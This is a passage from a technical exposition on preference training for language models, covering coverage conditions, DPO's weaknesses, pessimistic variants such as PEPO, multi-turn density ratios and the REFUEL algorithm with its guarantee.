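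Another example in their paper separates this kind of error from covariate shift. A model has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. In a common context, the right behavior is to produce $H$ fair coin flips, and the model produces a 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta/\sqrt{H})$. In a rare context, which has probability $1/H$, the right behavior is to produce only 1s, and the model produces a 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ per token. With $\theta = 0$, the model produces fair coin flips in both contexts, which is exactly right in the common one and wrong in the rare one, for a total squared distance of about $2/H$.

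Next-token prediction gives $\theta = 1$ instead. The rare context appears once in $H$ sequences, but it then contributes $H$ badly predicted tokens, whose combined log loss outweighs the small loss in the common context. With $H = 100$, the model produces on average 52.5 ones in the common context instead of 50. Each token's probability is only slightly off, but over the sequence the errors add up to half a standard deviation. The squared distance is about four times that of $\theta = 0$ at $H = 100$, and about 300 times at $H = 10{,}000$.

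None of this involves a shift in histories. The tokens are independent of one another given the context, so an earlier token can't cause a later error. The gap $G_h$ between the scores of the model's token probabilities on recorded prefixes and on its own prefixes would be zero for every $h$. Expert corrections on the model's own prefixes would not help, since they would only repeat what the data already contained. A more flexible model or a different training objective would help.

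In the button game, by contrast, the learner's error rate on the expert's games is as low as 1%, and the damage appears only when it plays for itself. A developer who sees quality fall as conversations get longer can therefore check for covariate shift by measuring the model's error on both the expert's histories and its own. Much higher error on its own histories is a sign of covariate shift. If the error is similar on both, the model may be unable to represent the behavior it is copying, or the training objective may have led to a poor compromise.

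In practice a model can have both problems. A model too limited to copy its expert will make some mistakes on recorded histories no matter how much data it sees. Each mistake can lead to a history that the expert would never have produced. Foster and colleagues note that if a limited class leaves an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, a learner that minimizes disagreements can again lose as much as $RH\epsilon$. If each step is worth at most one point, $R$ is at most $H$, and the bound is the original $H^2\epsilon$. Preference training adds a further difficulty because it is meant to move the model away from the policy that collected the data.

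## What offline preference data must cover: theory

In the $H^2\epsilon$ bound, every departure from the expert counts as a mistake, which makes sense when the learner's task is to copy. In preference training, some departures are improvements, and a developer with a fixed dataset can identify them only from the recorded comparisons.

This is possible when the data has what theorists call coverage, or concentrability, which roughly means that it contains enough of what the new policy will do. Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover, and in whether coverage applies to replies, turns or whole conversations.

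### Covering one good policy, or all of them

Take a single prompt and reply, and write $\mu$ for the data-collecting policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ by its average density ratio:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 1 if $\pi$ and the data-collecting policy are the same. If $\pi$ gives a certain reply 50% of the time and the data-collecting policy gave it 1% of the time, that reply alone adds $0.5 \times 50 = 25$ to the coefficient.

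This number limits how much an error can grow between the data and use. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error in the estimated reward of a reply. Training can make the average of $e^2$ small under $\mu$, because the recorded replies come from $\mu$, but in use the average under $\pi$ counts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}$$

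The equality reweights the recorded replies by their density ratios, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. If the typical error on the data is 0.02, a coefficient of 25 limits the average error in use to 0.1. A coefficient of 2,500 limits it only to 1, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some theorems use the largest density ratio instead of the average, which is a stricter requirement.

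Single-policy coverage means that the coefficient is small for the one policy the developer hopes to match. All-policy coverage means that it is small for every policy that training could produce. This is demanding because a policy can put all its weight on any one reply. If no density ratio may exceed $C$, the data-collecting policy must therefore give every possible reply a probability of at least $1/C$. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ ten-word replies, so $C$ would have to be at least $10^{30}$.

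Ordinary training still tends to need all-policy coverage. An algorithm that maximizes estimated reward favors replies whose reward it overestimates, and the worst overestimates are usually for replies with few comparisons. Suppose one reply has an estimated reward of 0.70 ± 0.02 and another has 0.80 ± 0.30. Plain maximization picks the second. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.68 and 0.50, and picks the first, which is better tested. This pessimism makes single-policy guarantees possible. Since the data-collecting policy has a coefficient of 1, such a guarantee also implies that, with enough data, the trained model will not be much worse than that policy.

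### A perfect fit with weight on an untested reply

DPO has no such protection. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a case that has no prompt and three possible replies. The reference policy, which also collected the data, produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective also never produces $y_3$.

Now multiply the best policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$ by the same factor, $e^{-s/\beta}$. The implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, becomes too low by $s$ for both replies. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so $s$ cancels and the loss stays exactly where it was. But the two probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the rest goes to $y_3$:

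$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-s/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 0.01 puts 9.5% of the weight on $y_3$, and a shift of 0.1 puts 63% on it. No recorded comparison involves $y_3$, so it could be an arbitrarily bad reply.

Earlier counterexamples allow an arbitrarily large shift in the implicit reward. Song and colleagues assume more than the DPO loss guarantees. They assume that the implicit reward itself is accurate on the data, not only the differences. A small shift satisfies this assumption and still leaves some probability on $y_3$. Since the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence is then infinite, however small that probability is.

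The result shows that a bad policy can fit the data as well as the best one, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a policy. Real language models also give every reply a nonzero probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference policy gave $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-20}$, the 9.5% on $y_3$ would add only about 4.2 to the KL divergence. The DPO models that Song and colleagues trained to summarize posts had divergences of 45 and 69, so an extra 4 would go unnoticed.

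This can happen even though Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective with a KL penalty. Computing that penalty requires sampling from the trained policy to see how often $y_3$ appears, and DPO uses only recorded replies. Reinforcement learning with a reward model does draw these samples. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, and the data need only cover policies within that distance. This requirement is weaker than all-policy coverage, but it can still be hard to meet, because a policy with a modest KL divergence may have enormous density ratios, as the example with $10^{-20}$ shows.

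Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh replies from the current model, which need no labels. On the summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. DPO lowered the follow-up score from 7.89 to 7.41, while HyPO lowered it only to 7.75. The table gives no error margins, so the difference is only suggestive. HyPO also draws its prompts from the dataset, so in a long conversation the penalty would apply only to replies that follow recorded histories.

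### Two pessimistic repairs

Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO. They add a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$, so the objective now penalizes the same quantity that inflates the error. In the loss, the logarithm of the density ratio $z$ gives way to

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The added $z$ limits how large the density ratio can get. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a rare reply is worth one unit of reward more than its rival, and the rival keeps its original probability. To fit this preference, DPO makes the rare reply $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before, while chi-squared preference optimization makes it 8.8 times as likely. In general, if rewards span a range $R$, the optimal density ratio can reach $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty but only about $1 + R/\beta$ under the combined penalty.

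With a well-chosen $\beta$, the resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure and $V$ a limit on the differences between implicit rewards. The right $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows in advance. A default setting still gives a guarantee, but with $C^{\pi^*}$ outside the square root.

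The new loss, like DPO's, depends only on recorded pairs, so by itself it would not rule out a policy that moves weight to $y_3$. The theorem rules out such a policy by assuming that the limit $V$ holds for every possible reply, recorded or not. A weight of 9.5% on a reply with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ corresponds to an implicit reward of about $10^{18}$ under $\phi$, far beyond any sensible limit. Under DPO's logarithm, the same weight corresponds to a reward of 4.4, which looks unremarkable.

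Huang and colleagues also assume that the reference policy wrote the data. Many datasets don't meet this condition. The replies in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO that doesn't need them:

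1. Split the comparisons into equal parts and train a separate DPO-style policy on each.
2. Score a reply by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after a correction that puts them on a common scale.
3. To answer a prompt, draw a reply from one of the policies and accept it with a probability equal to its score divided by that policy's own figure. If it fails, draw again.

If three policies give a reply probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, its score is the lowest of these, 0.01. If only one policy has moved probability to an untested reply, the score therefore excludes most of that increase. The increase can remain if the other policies have moved probability to the same reply, which may sometimes happen because they all start from the same model and could generalize in the same wrong direction.

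Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for finite lists of prompts and replies, without generalization between them. The bound grows with the square of the number of possible replies, so it is too large to be informative for language. Their experiments are better evidence for PEPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a single-turn test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PEPO beat its starting model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for chi-squared preference optimization. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's leveled off. In May 2026, Barla and colleagues still considered it an open problem to find a DPO-like method with a guarantee for general model classes when the data-collecting policy is unknown.

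All these results concern single replies. The prompt comes from a fixed distribution, and nothing the model writes can change the next one.

### Density ratios over several turns

The probability of a conversation history is a product of reply probabilities and user probabilities. If the same users talk to both policies, the users' part cancels in the density ratio, which leaves

$$\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s_h)}{d_h^{\mu}(s_h)} = \prod_{j=1}^{h-1}\frac{\pi(y_j\mid s_j)}{\mu(y_j\mid s_j)}$$

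If each reply is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy, the ratio is 7.6 after five replies and 58 after ten.

Suppose that an assistant gives either a brief or a detailed reply at each turn. The data-collecting policy was brief 40% of the time, and the trained model is brief 60% of the time, a modest ratio of 1.5. Ten brief replies in a row then occur in 0.6% of the trained model's conversations but in only 0.01% of the recorded ones, so a dataset of 10,000 conversations would contain about one example. Most conversations mix the two styles and have smaller ratios, so the average ratio $C^\pi$ grows more slowly, by a factor of 1.17 per turn. This growth is still exponential, and the average rises from 4.7 after ten turns to about 2,200 after fifty.

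Replies also differ in wording. If a policy makes each of the 100 tokens in a reply 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes 131 times as likely. Coverage of exact text can therefore be poor after a single turn.

### Why whole-conversation preferences can hide the answer

Lang and colleagues recommend asking raters to compare complete conversations. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) analyze what can be learned from such comparisons. They distinguish trajectory coverage, which limits the density ratio of a complete conversation, from state-action coverage, which limits the ratio for each pair of state and reply, however the conversation reached that state. A state-action ratio averages the trajectory ratios of all conversations that contain that state and reply, so it can never exceed the largest trajectory ratio and may be far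 smaller.

Zhan and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is not enough. In a dialogue version of their counterexample, the assistant's last two replies can each be brief or detailed, and the state records only the turn number. Every recorded conversation has one of each, and the two orders are equally common. The users give a point either for each brief reply or for each detailed one, and the learner doesn't know which.

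Every recorded conversation scores exactly one point in both cases. Either conversation in a comparison is therefore equally likely to be preferred, and even with unlimited data a learner can't tell whether users like brief or detailed replies. The best policy gives two replies of the right kind and scores two points. A learner has to guess, and in at least one of the two cases it will average no more than one point. State-action coverage still looks good because half of the recorded replies at each turn are brief, so no ratio exceeds 2. But the trajectory ratio is infinite because no recorded conversation has two brief replies or two detailed ones.

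Learning is possible with trajectory coverage. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every reward model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then searches for the policy with the highest worst-case score across them, measured relative to a reference such as the recorded conversations. This search is impractical with neural networks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces it with a game in which a reward model is trained to lower the policy's score while staying close to the fitted rewards. The guarantee still assumes trajectory coverage, even though the reward is a sum over steps.

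### What a memoryless data policy adds

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. For rewards of up to one point per step, they prove that a pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most the order of

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^*)$ is the largest state-action ratio for $\pi^*$ alone, and $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, each with one overall score. If coverage stays the same, doubling $H$ multiplies the data needed for the same shortfall by 16. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $H$ when the data contain only overall scores. For comparisons between trajectories, they obtain the same leading term multiplied by constants that depend on how raters choose.

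Those constants could be large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between two conversations whose total rewards differ by ten points is almost certain, so it reveals little about the exact gap. Zhan and colleagues' bound includes a factor for this effect, about 5 if total rewards span one point and about 22,000 if they span ten. Using a single final reward between 0 and 1 avoids most of the problem.

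The two results differ because Ren and Xie assume that the data-collecting policy is memoryless, meaning that it chooses each reply from the current state alone. (They also assume that the learner's model classes are rich enough to contain the true rewards and values.) In the hard case, the last reply is always the opposite of the one before, which no memoryless policy could ensure because the state is the same either way. A policy that chose brief and detailed replies independently and equally often would produce two brief replies in a quarter of the conversations and two detailed ones in another quarter. Comparisons between these would soon show what the users like. Both results hold for rewards that are sums over steps, so the form of the reward does not explain the difference.

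Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show why the assumption helps in general. Consider the error in a conversation's estimated total reward, which is a sum of errors at each turn. A small total can hide large errors that cancel, such as $+1$ at one turn and $-1$ at the next. But if the data-collecting policy is memoryless, what came before a state is independent of what comes after it, so the variances add:

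$$\mathrm{Var}(e_{\text{before}} + e_{\text{after}} \mid s_h) = \mathrm{Var}(e_{\text{before}} \mid s_h) + \mathrm{Var}(e_{\text{after}} \mid s_h)$$

If the total error is always small, then at any state that appears often in the data, the error before that state and the error after it must each be nearly constant. A new policy may join beginnings and endings that no recorded conversation joined, but its errors still cancel as long as it passes through these states. Jia and colleagues conclude that the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most order $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ from the data to the new policy, whatever the trajectory ratio.

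This can fail when the total reward is not a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider a score of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as when a judge fails a whole conversation for one false statement. Even with a state-action ratio of at most 2, any learner may need a number of trajectories that doubles with each added step. Bringing the expected shortfall below one eighth takes at least 256 trajectories for ten steps and 262,144 for twenty.

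### When the state is the whole transcript

In dialogue, the state is normally the full transcript, so every data-collecting policy is memoryless because the state already contains the whole history. This holds even for a dataset written by several models, because any distribution over conversations defines a probability for each reply given the transcript so far.

When the state is the transcript so far and the action is the next reply, the last state and action together make up the complete conversation. Each trajectory ratio is therefore also a state-action ratio. No state-action ratio can exceed the largest trajectory ratio, so the two kinds of coverage are identical. Jia and colleagues likewise note that for models that add one token at a time, state-action coverage "essentially reduces to" trajectory coverage. They expect their tighter bound to help in settings such as robotics, where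 different paths can lead to the same state.

The hard case confirms this. Once the state includes the previous reply, the data contain no brief reply in the state "the last reply was brief", so the state-action ratio is infinite too. Ren and Xie's bound then gives no guarantee, so it no longer conflicts with Zhan and colleagues. In the milder example, where the ratio is 1.5 per turn, going from five turns to ten multiplies the data that Ren and Xie's bound requires by 16 because of the longer horizon and by another 7.6 because of coverage.

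Comparing single replies within a shared history, as last-turn training does, does not avoid the problem. Zhan and colleagues analyze this format for raters who judge each reply by its Q-value under the best policy. The format helps by shrinking the range of rewards that matters to the gap between two replies. But the data must still cover the histories that the best policy reaches, and the density ratio of those histories is the same product as before.

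### Relief from similar histories

We can therefore avoid exponential growth only by treating different transcripts as alike. One way is to use a coarser state. Suppose that only the style of the previous reply affects what users do and how they score the next reply, and that the data-collecting policy's replies also depended on nothing earlier. The state-action ratio is then at most $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ at any turn, including the fiftieth. The condition on the data-collecting policy is easy to violate. If a terse model wrote some of the conversations and a wordy model wrote the others, all the earlier replies help to predict the next one, and errors that cancel in the data may not cancel when the trained policy is used.

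The model can also carry over what it learned from one case to others with shared features. Song and colleagues give an example with three replies, where $y_2$ lies halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$ in its features and the reference policy gives each reply a third of the time. If the data compare only $y_2$ and $y_3$, and raters value $y_2$ one unit more, DPO with $\beta = 1$ makes $y_2$ about 2.7 times as likely as $y_3$. Because the policy depends only on the features, it must also make $y_1$ 2.7 times as likely as $y_2$. The probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ become 67%, 24% and 9%. Both replies in the data have become less likely, while $y_1$, which no rater saw, has become more likely. This may explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred and rejected replies together. The result is correct if the reward depends on the features in the same way as the policy does.

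Zhan and colleagues' main guarantee already allows for such generalization. Its coverage coefficient considers only the errors that some reward model in the chosen class could make. Suppose the reward depends only on the number of brief replies. When the assistant moves from 40% to 60% brief replies, the average number over ten turns rises from 4 to 6. Two recorded conversations typically differ by 2.19, so the data already contain differences as large as the one the learner has to judge. The squared coefficient is $(2/2.19)^2 = 0.83$, and it grows in proportion to $H$. The table compares it with the other two measures. Each of the three would take the place of $C$ in a bound of the form $\sqrt{C/n}$.

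| Turns | Largest density ratio | Average density ratio | Coefficient if only the number of brief replies matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 58 | 4.7 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 640 million | 2,200 | 4.2 |

The improvement depends on the assumption about the reward. If users like brief replies but lose patience after the sixth in a row, a model that only counts brief replies will recommend ten, and the data will contain almost no evidence against this. The data must also vary in the feature that matters. In the hard case, every conversation has exactly one brief reply among the last two, so even a model that counts brief replies learns nothing. The guarantee assumes that the users' responses are known. If the learner has to estimate them from the same data, the bound has another term with its own coverage requirement.

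A language model learns its features during training, so nobody can calculate this coefficient for a real chatbot beforehand. Only experiments can show whether a misunderstanding the model creates resembles the recorded ones closely enough for the right response to carry over.

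## Regressing relative future rewards: the method and its guarantee

A developer can have the model in training produce new histories instead of relying on the recorded ones being similar enough. REFUEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in October 2024, does this in every round of training. It extends REBEL, a method for single replies that mostly the same researchers published in April 2024. Both methods turn reinforcement learning into a series of least-squares fits.

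### REBEL: fitting the policy to differences in reward

Like DPO, REBEL trades expected reward against a KL penalty. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this in rounds. Round $t$ starts from the current policy $\pi_t$ and looks for

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in DPO, so a larger $\eta$ permits a larger change. The penalty measures distance from the current policy, rather than from the model before preference training as in DPO, so it limits each step but not how far the model moves over many rounds.

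The exact solution multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one reply from the equation for another removes $Z(x)$, as it did in DPO:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right) = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

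The left side compares how much the update changes the log-probabilities of the two replies. No real model can satisfy the equation for every pair, so REBEL samples pairs, scores both replies with a reward model, and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides.

DPO learns only which reply won, while REBEL also uses the margin, so a reward gap of 0.1 calls for a tenth of the change that a gap of 1 does. To see whether the margin helps, Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with an iterative version of DPO that also generated fresh pairs in each round but used only which reply won. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models to summarize posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. REBEL won 70.2% of the comparisons, iterative DPO 63.1% and ordinary offline DPO 53.7%.

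A method can also deal with $Z(x)$ without pairing replies. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the squared-loss methods behind the Kimi models, which fit one reply at a time. One version replaces the unknown term $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x)$ with the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. If two equally likely replies earn 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, while the true term is 0.62 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\eta = 0.1$. The error nearly disappears when the steps are small, but pairing avoids it at any step size.

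### From rewards to Q-values

A reward model can score a single reply as soon as the policy has written it. In a conversation the score arrives only at the end, so REFUEL puts the reply's Q-value in place of its reward. The objective becomes

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{h,\; s_h\sim d_h^{\pi_t}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y_h\sim\pi}\,Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big)[s_h]\Big]$$

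where $h$ is a turn picked at random and the history $s_h$ comes from a conversation that the current policy held itself. This choice of histories is the answer to covariate shift.

The Q-value measures how well a reply works when the current policy finishes the conversation. Each update therefore favors the reply that would work best if the model's behavior in later turns stayed the same. A clarifying question, for example, has a high Q-value only if the current model can use the answer well. If it can't yet, the update may discourage the question, and a later round has to reverse this once the model has improved.

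During one update the histories and Q-values stay fixed, so the objective splits into a separate problem for each history. The algebra is then the same as before. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h\mid s_h) = \frac{\pi_t(y_h\mid s_h)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h)\big)}{Z(s_h)}$$

and solving for the Q-value gives

$$Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log Z(s_h) + \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid s_h)}\right)$$

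A second reply $y_h'$ to the same history has the same $Z(s_h)$, which cancels in the difference. For any candidate policy $\pi$, define the fitted gap

$$f_\pi = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'_h\mid s_h)}\right)$$

Let $\Delta Q$ be the Q-value of $y_h$ minus that of $y'_h$. The ideal update makes $f_\pi$ equal to $\Delta Q$, so the loss to minimize is

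$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_\pi - \Delta Q\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose the model has only two possible replies and gives each half the time, their Q-values differ by 1, and $\eta = 1$. Training has to raise the fitted gap from 0 to 1. This multiplies the odds of the better reply by $e$, from 1 to 2.72, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the difference is the same in the next round, the probability rises to 0.88. With $\eta = 0.1$, one round would raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.525.

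The right $\eta$ depends on the scale of the scores. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues set $\eta$ to 100 in the first round and 10 in the second, and did not rescale the reward model's scores. At $\eta = 100$, a score gap of 0.01 changes the odds as much as a gap of 1 does at $\eta = 1$.

### Two continuations from one history

Nobody knows the Q-values. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate them with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished transcript. REFUEL does without one by playing the conversation on. Let the model give reply $y_h$ and finish the conversation, and call the final score $R$. Its average is the Q-value of $y_h$. Now return to the same history, let the model reply afresh with $y_h'$, play on independently, and call that score $R'$. The average of $R - R'$ is then exactly the difference in Q-values, so it is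 an unbiased estimate. REFUEL minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_\pi - (R - R')\big)^2\Big]$$

One pair of continuations can be badly misleading, but this does not shift the target of the regression. For a given history and pair of replies,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_\pi - (R-R')\big)^2\Big] = \Big(f_\pi - \mathbb{E}[R-R']\Big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R-R')$$

and the variance does not depend on the policy being fitted. If the observed gap is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is 2 for a fitted gap of either 0 or 2, and it reaches its minimum of 1 at the correct gap of 1.

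Gao and colleagues note that paired continuations can be used with any single-turn method that learns from pairs, but methods that record only which continuation won may favor the worse action when the future is uncertain. Suppose that an assistant can either ask what the user means, which always leads to a final score of 0.6, or guess. A guess is right 60% of the time and then leads to a score of 0.7, while a wrong guess leads to 0.1. The Q-value of guessing is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$, so asking is better by 0.14. Yet guessing wins 60% of the paired comparisons, so DPO trained on them would make the model guess more. The squared loss averages the score gaps and therefore favors asking.

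Going without a critic adds noise. Suppose that two replies have Q-values of 0.8 and 0.7, and that the final score after either one varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, because users react differently and the model samples its later replies. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.28, nearly three times the 0.1 gap it is used to estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better reply gets the higher score in only 64% of pairs. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would require averaging over 32 pairs.

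The noise would be worse if the two replies didn't share a history, because some conversations are going badly by turn $h$ whatever the assistant says next, and some are going well. If expected scores vary between histories with a standard deviation of 0.3, comparing replies from two unrelated conversations would raise the standard deviation of the difference from 0.28 to 0.51. Gao and colleagues show that, in a linear approximation of the update, each reply's Q-value serves as a baseline for the other, so training responds only to the difference between the two replies.

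The noise also depends on the turn. No user message follows the last reply, so there is no noise at that turn if the reward model always gives the same transcript the same score. At the first turn of a long conversation, every later message can still vary. The replies that most influence the rest of the conversation therefore usually have effects that are the hardest to measure.

REFUEL does not need 32 pairs for every history, because the network can combine data from similar histories. In linear regression with $d$ features, $n$ pairs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error in the fitted gaps is about $d\sigma^2/n$. With 1,000 features, 64,000 pairs and the variance of 0.08 from the example, the average squared error is about 0.00125, so a typical error is about 0.035. That is small enough to detect a gap of 0.1 if the features can represent the true gaps.

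A good critic also pools evidence across conversations, and its prediction of a reply's result does not depend on the luck of a single continuation. But its errors bias the update, and it is another large network to train and keep in memory. PPO, long the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, needs four large networks: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model. Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their comparisons because of the computing resources it requires, so their experiments do not show whether a critic would have done better than paired continuations.

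### One round of training

In the version with a simulated user, a round of REFUEL works as follows.

1. Take an opening message from a dataset. Pick a length $H$ between one and five turns at random, and then a turn $h$ from 1 to $H$.
2. Let the current model talk with the user until turn $H$. Everything up to the user's message at turn $h$ is the roll-in, and the rest is the first continuation.
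3. Cut the transcript back to that message. Let the model reply again and continue to turn $H$.
4. Score both finished conversations with the reward model.
5. Do the same for all the opening messages, then adjust the policy to minimize the squared loss.
6. Begin the next round with the adjusted policy.

The only probabilities in the loss are those of the two replies at turn $h$. Later replies affect the loss through the scores, and the model learns to write them from other conversations in which a later turn is selected. Gao and colleagues pick one turn per conversation to save computation. In a five-turn conversation, generating a second continuation from one random turn takes three extra replies on average, while doing so from every turn would take fifteen.

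Each training pair requires an average of five assistant replies and three follow-up user messages. The main experiment used roughly 64,000 opening messages, so each round required about 320,000 replies and 190,000 user messages. Last-turn training on recorded histories needs only two new replies per pair and no new user messages. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for two rounds, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the user.

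A small history mismatch remains because the model changes while it trains on a batch, but the histories in the batch come from the model as it was at the start of the round. The final model therefore never trains on its own histories. The KL penalty limits the mismatch, and shorter rounds reduce it further. In a second set of experiments, Gao and colleagues collected new conversations after every 32 prompts.

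### The guarantee

REFUEL's main theorem compares the trained policies with any other policy $\pi^*$, which need not be the best possible one. It rests on two assumptions. The regression must succeed on average: over the histories and replies that $\pi_t$ produces, the squared error between the fitted gap and the true difference in Q-values is at most $\epsilon$ in every round. The conversations must also cover $\pi^*$, which means that these two ratios are finite for every policy $\pi_t$ along the way:

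$$C_s = \max_{t,\,h,\,s_h}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s_h)}{d_h^{\pi_t}(s_h)}, \qquad C_y = \max_{t,\,h,\,s_h,\,y_h}\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid s_h)}$$

Write $\bar r(\pi)$ for the expected final reward, $N$ for the number of rounds and $Y$ for the number of possible replies. If training starts from a policy that gives every possible reply the same probability, and $\eta$ is suitably chosen, then at least one of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ satisfies

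$$\bar r(\pi^*) - \bar r(\pi_t) \;\le\; 2MH\sqrt{\frac{\ln Y}{N}} + H\sqrt{\frac{C_s\,C_y\,\epsilon}{2}}$$

Here $M$ is a limit on how much better or worse than average the fitted update can rate any reply.

The proof begins like the one for DAgger, by switching from one policy to the other a turn at a time. The difference in expected reward is a sum over turns of the advantage of $\pi^*$, which is how much better its replies are than the current policy's average reply, in histories that $\pi^*$ reaches. Let $\hat A_t$ be the advantage as the regression estimates it. For any history, the update then guarantees that

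$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\hat A_t\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\|\pi_t\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}\big) + \eta^2M^2$$

Whenever $\pi^*$ has a clear advantage, the update moves the policy closer to $\pi^*$. The distance between them starts at no more than $\ln Y$ and cannot fall below zero, so the advantage cannot stay large for many rounds, which gives the first term of the bound. The second term accounts for errors in $\hat A_t$. Training keeps these errors small on the current policy's conversations, and the coverage ratios limit how much larger they can be on conversations from $\pi^*$.

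The regression can succeed only if the model class contains a good approximation to the ideal update of each policy in it. Gao and colleagues call this approximate policy completeness. It requires that for every policy $\pi$ in the class there be another policy $\pi'$ in the class, and some function $g$ of the history, for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi'(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)} + g(s_h) - Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,y_h)\right)^2\right]$$

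is small. The function $g$ can be as complicated as necessary. It is the same for both replies in a pair, so REFUEL never has to learn it.

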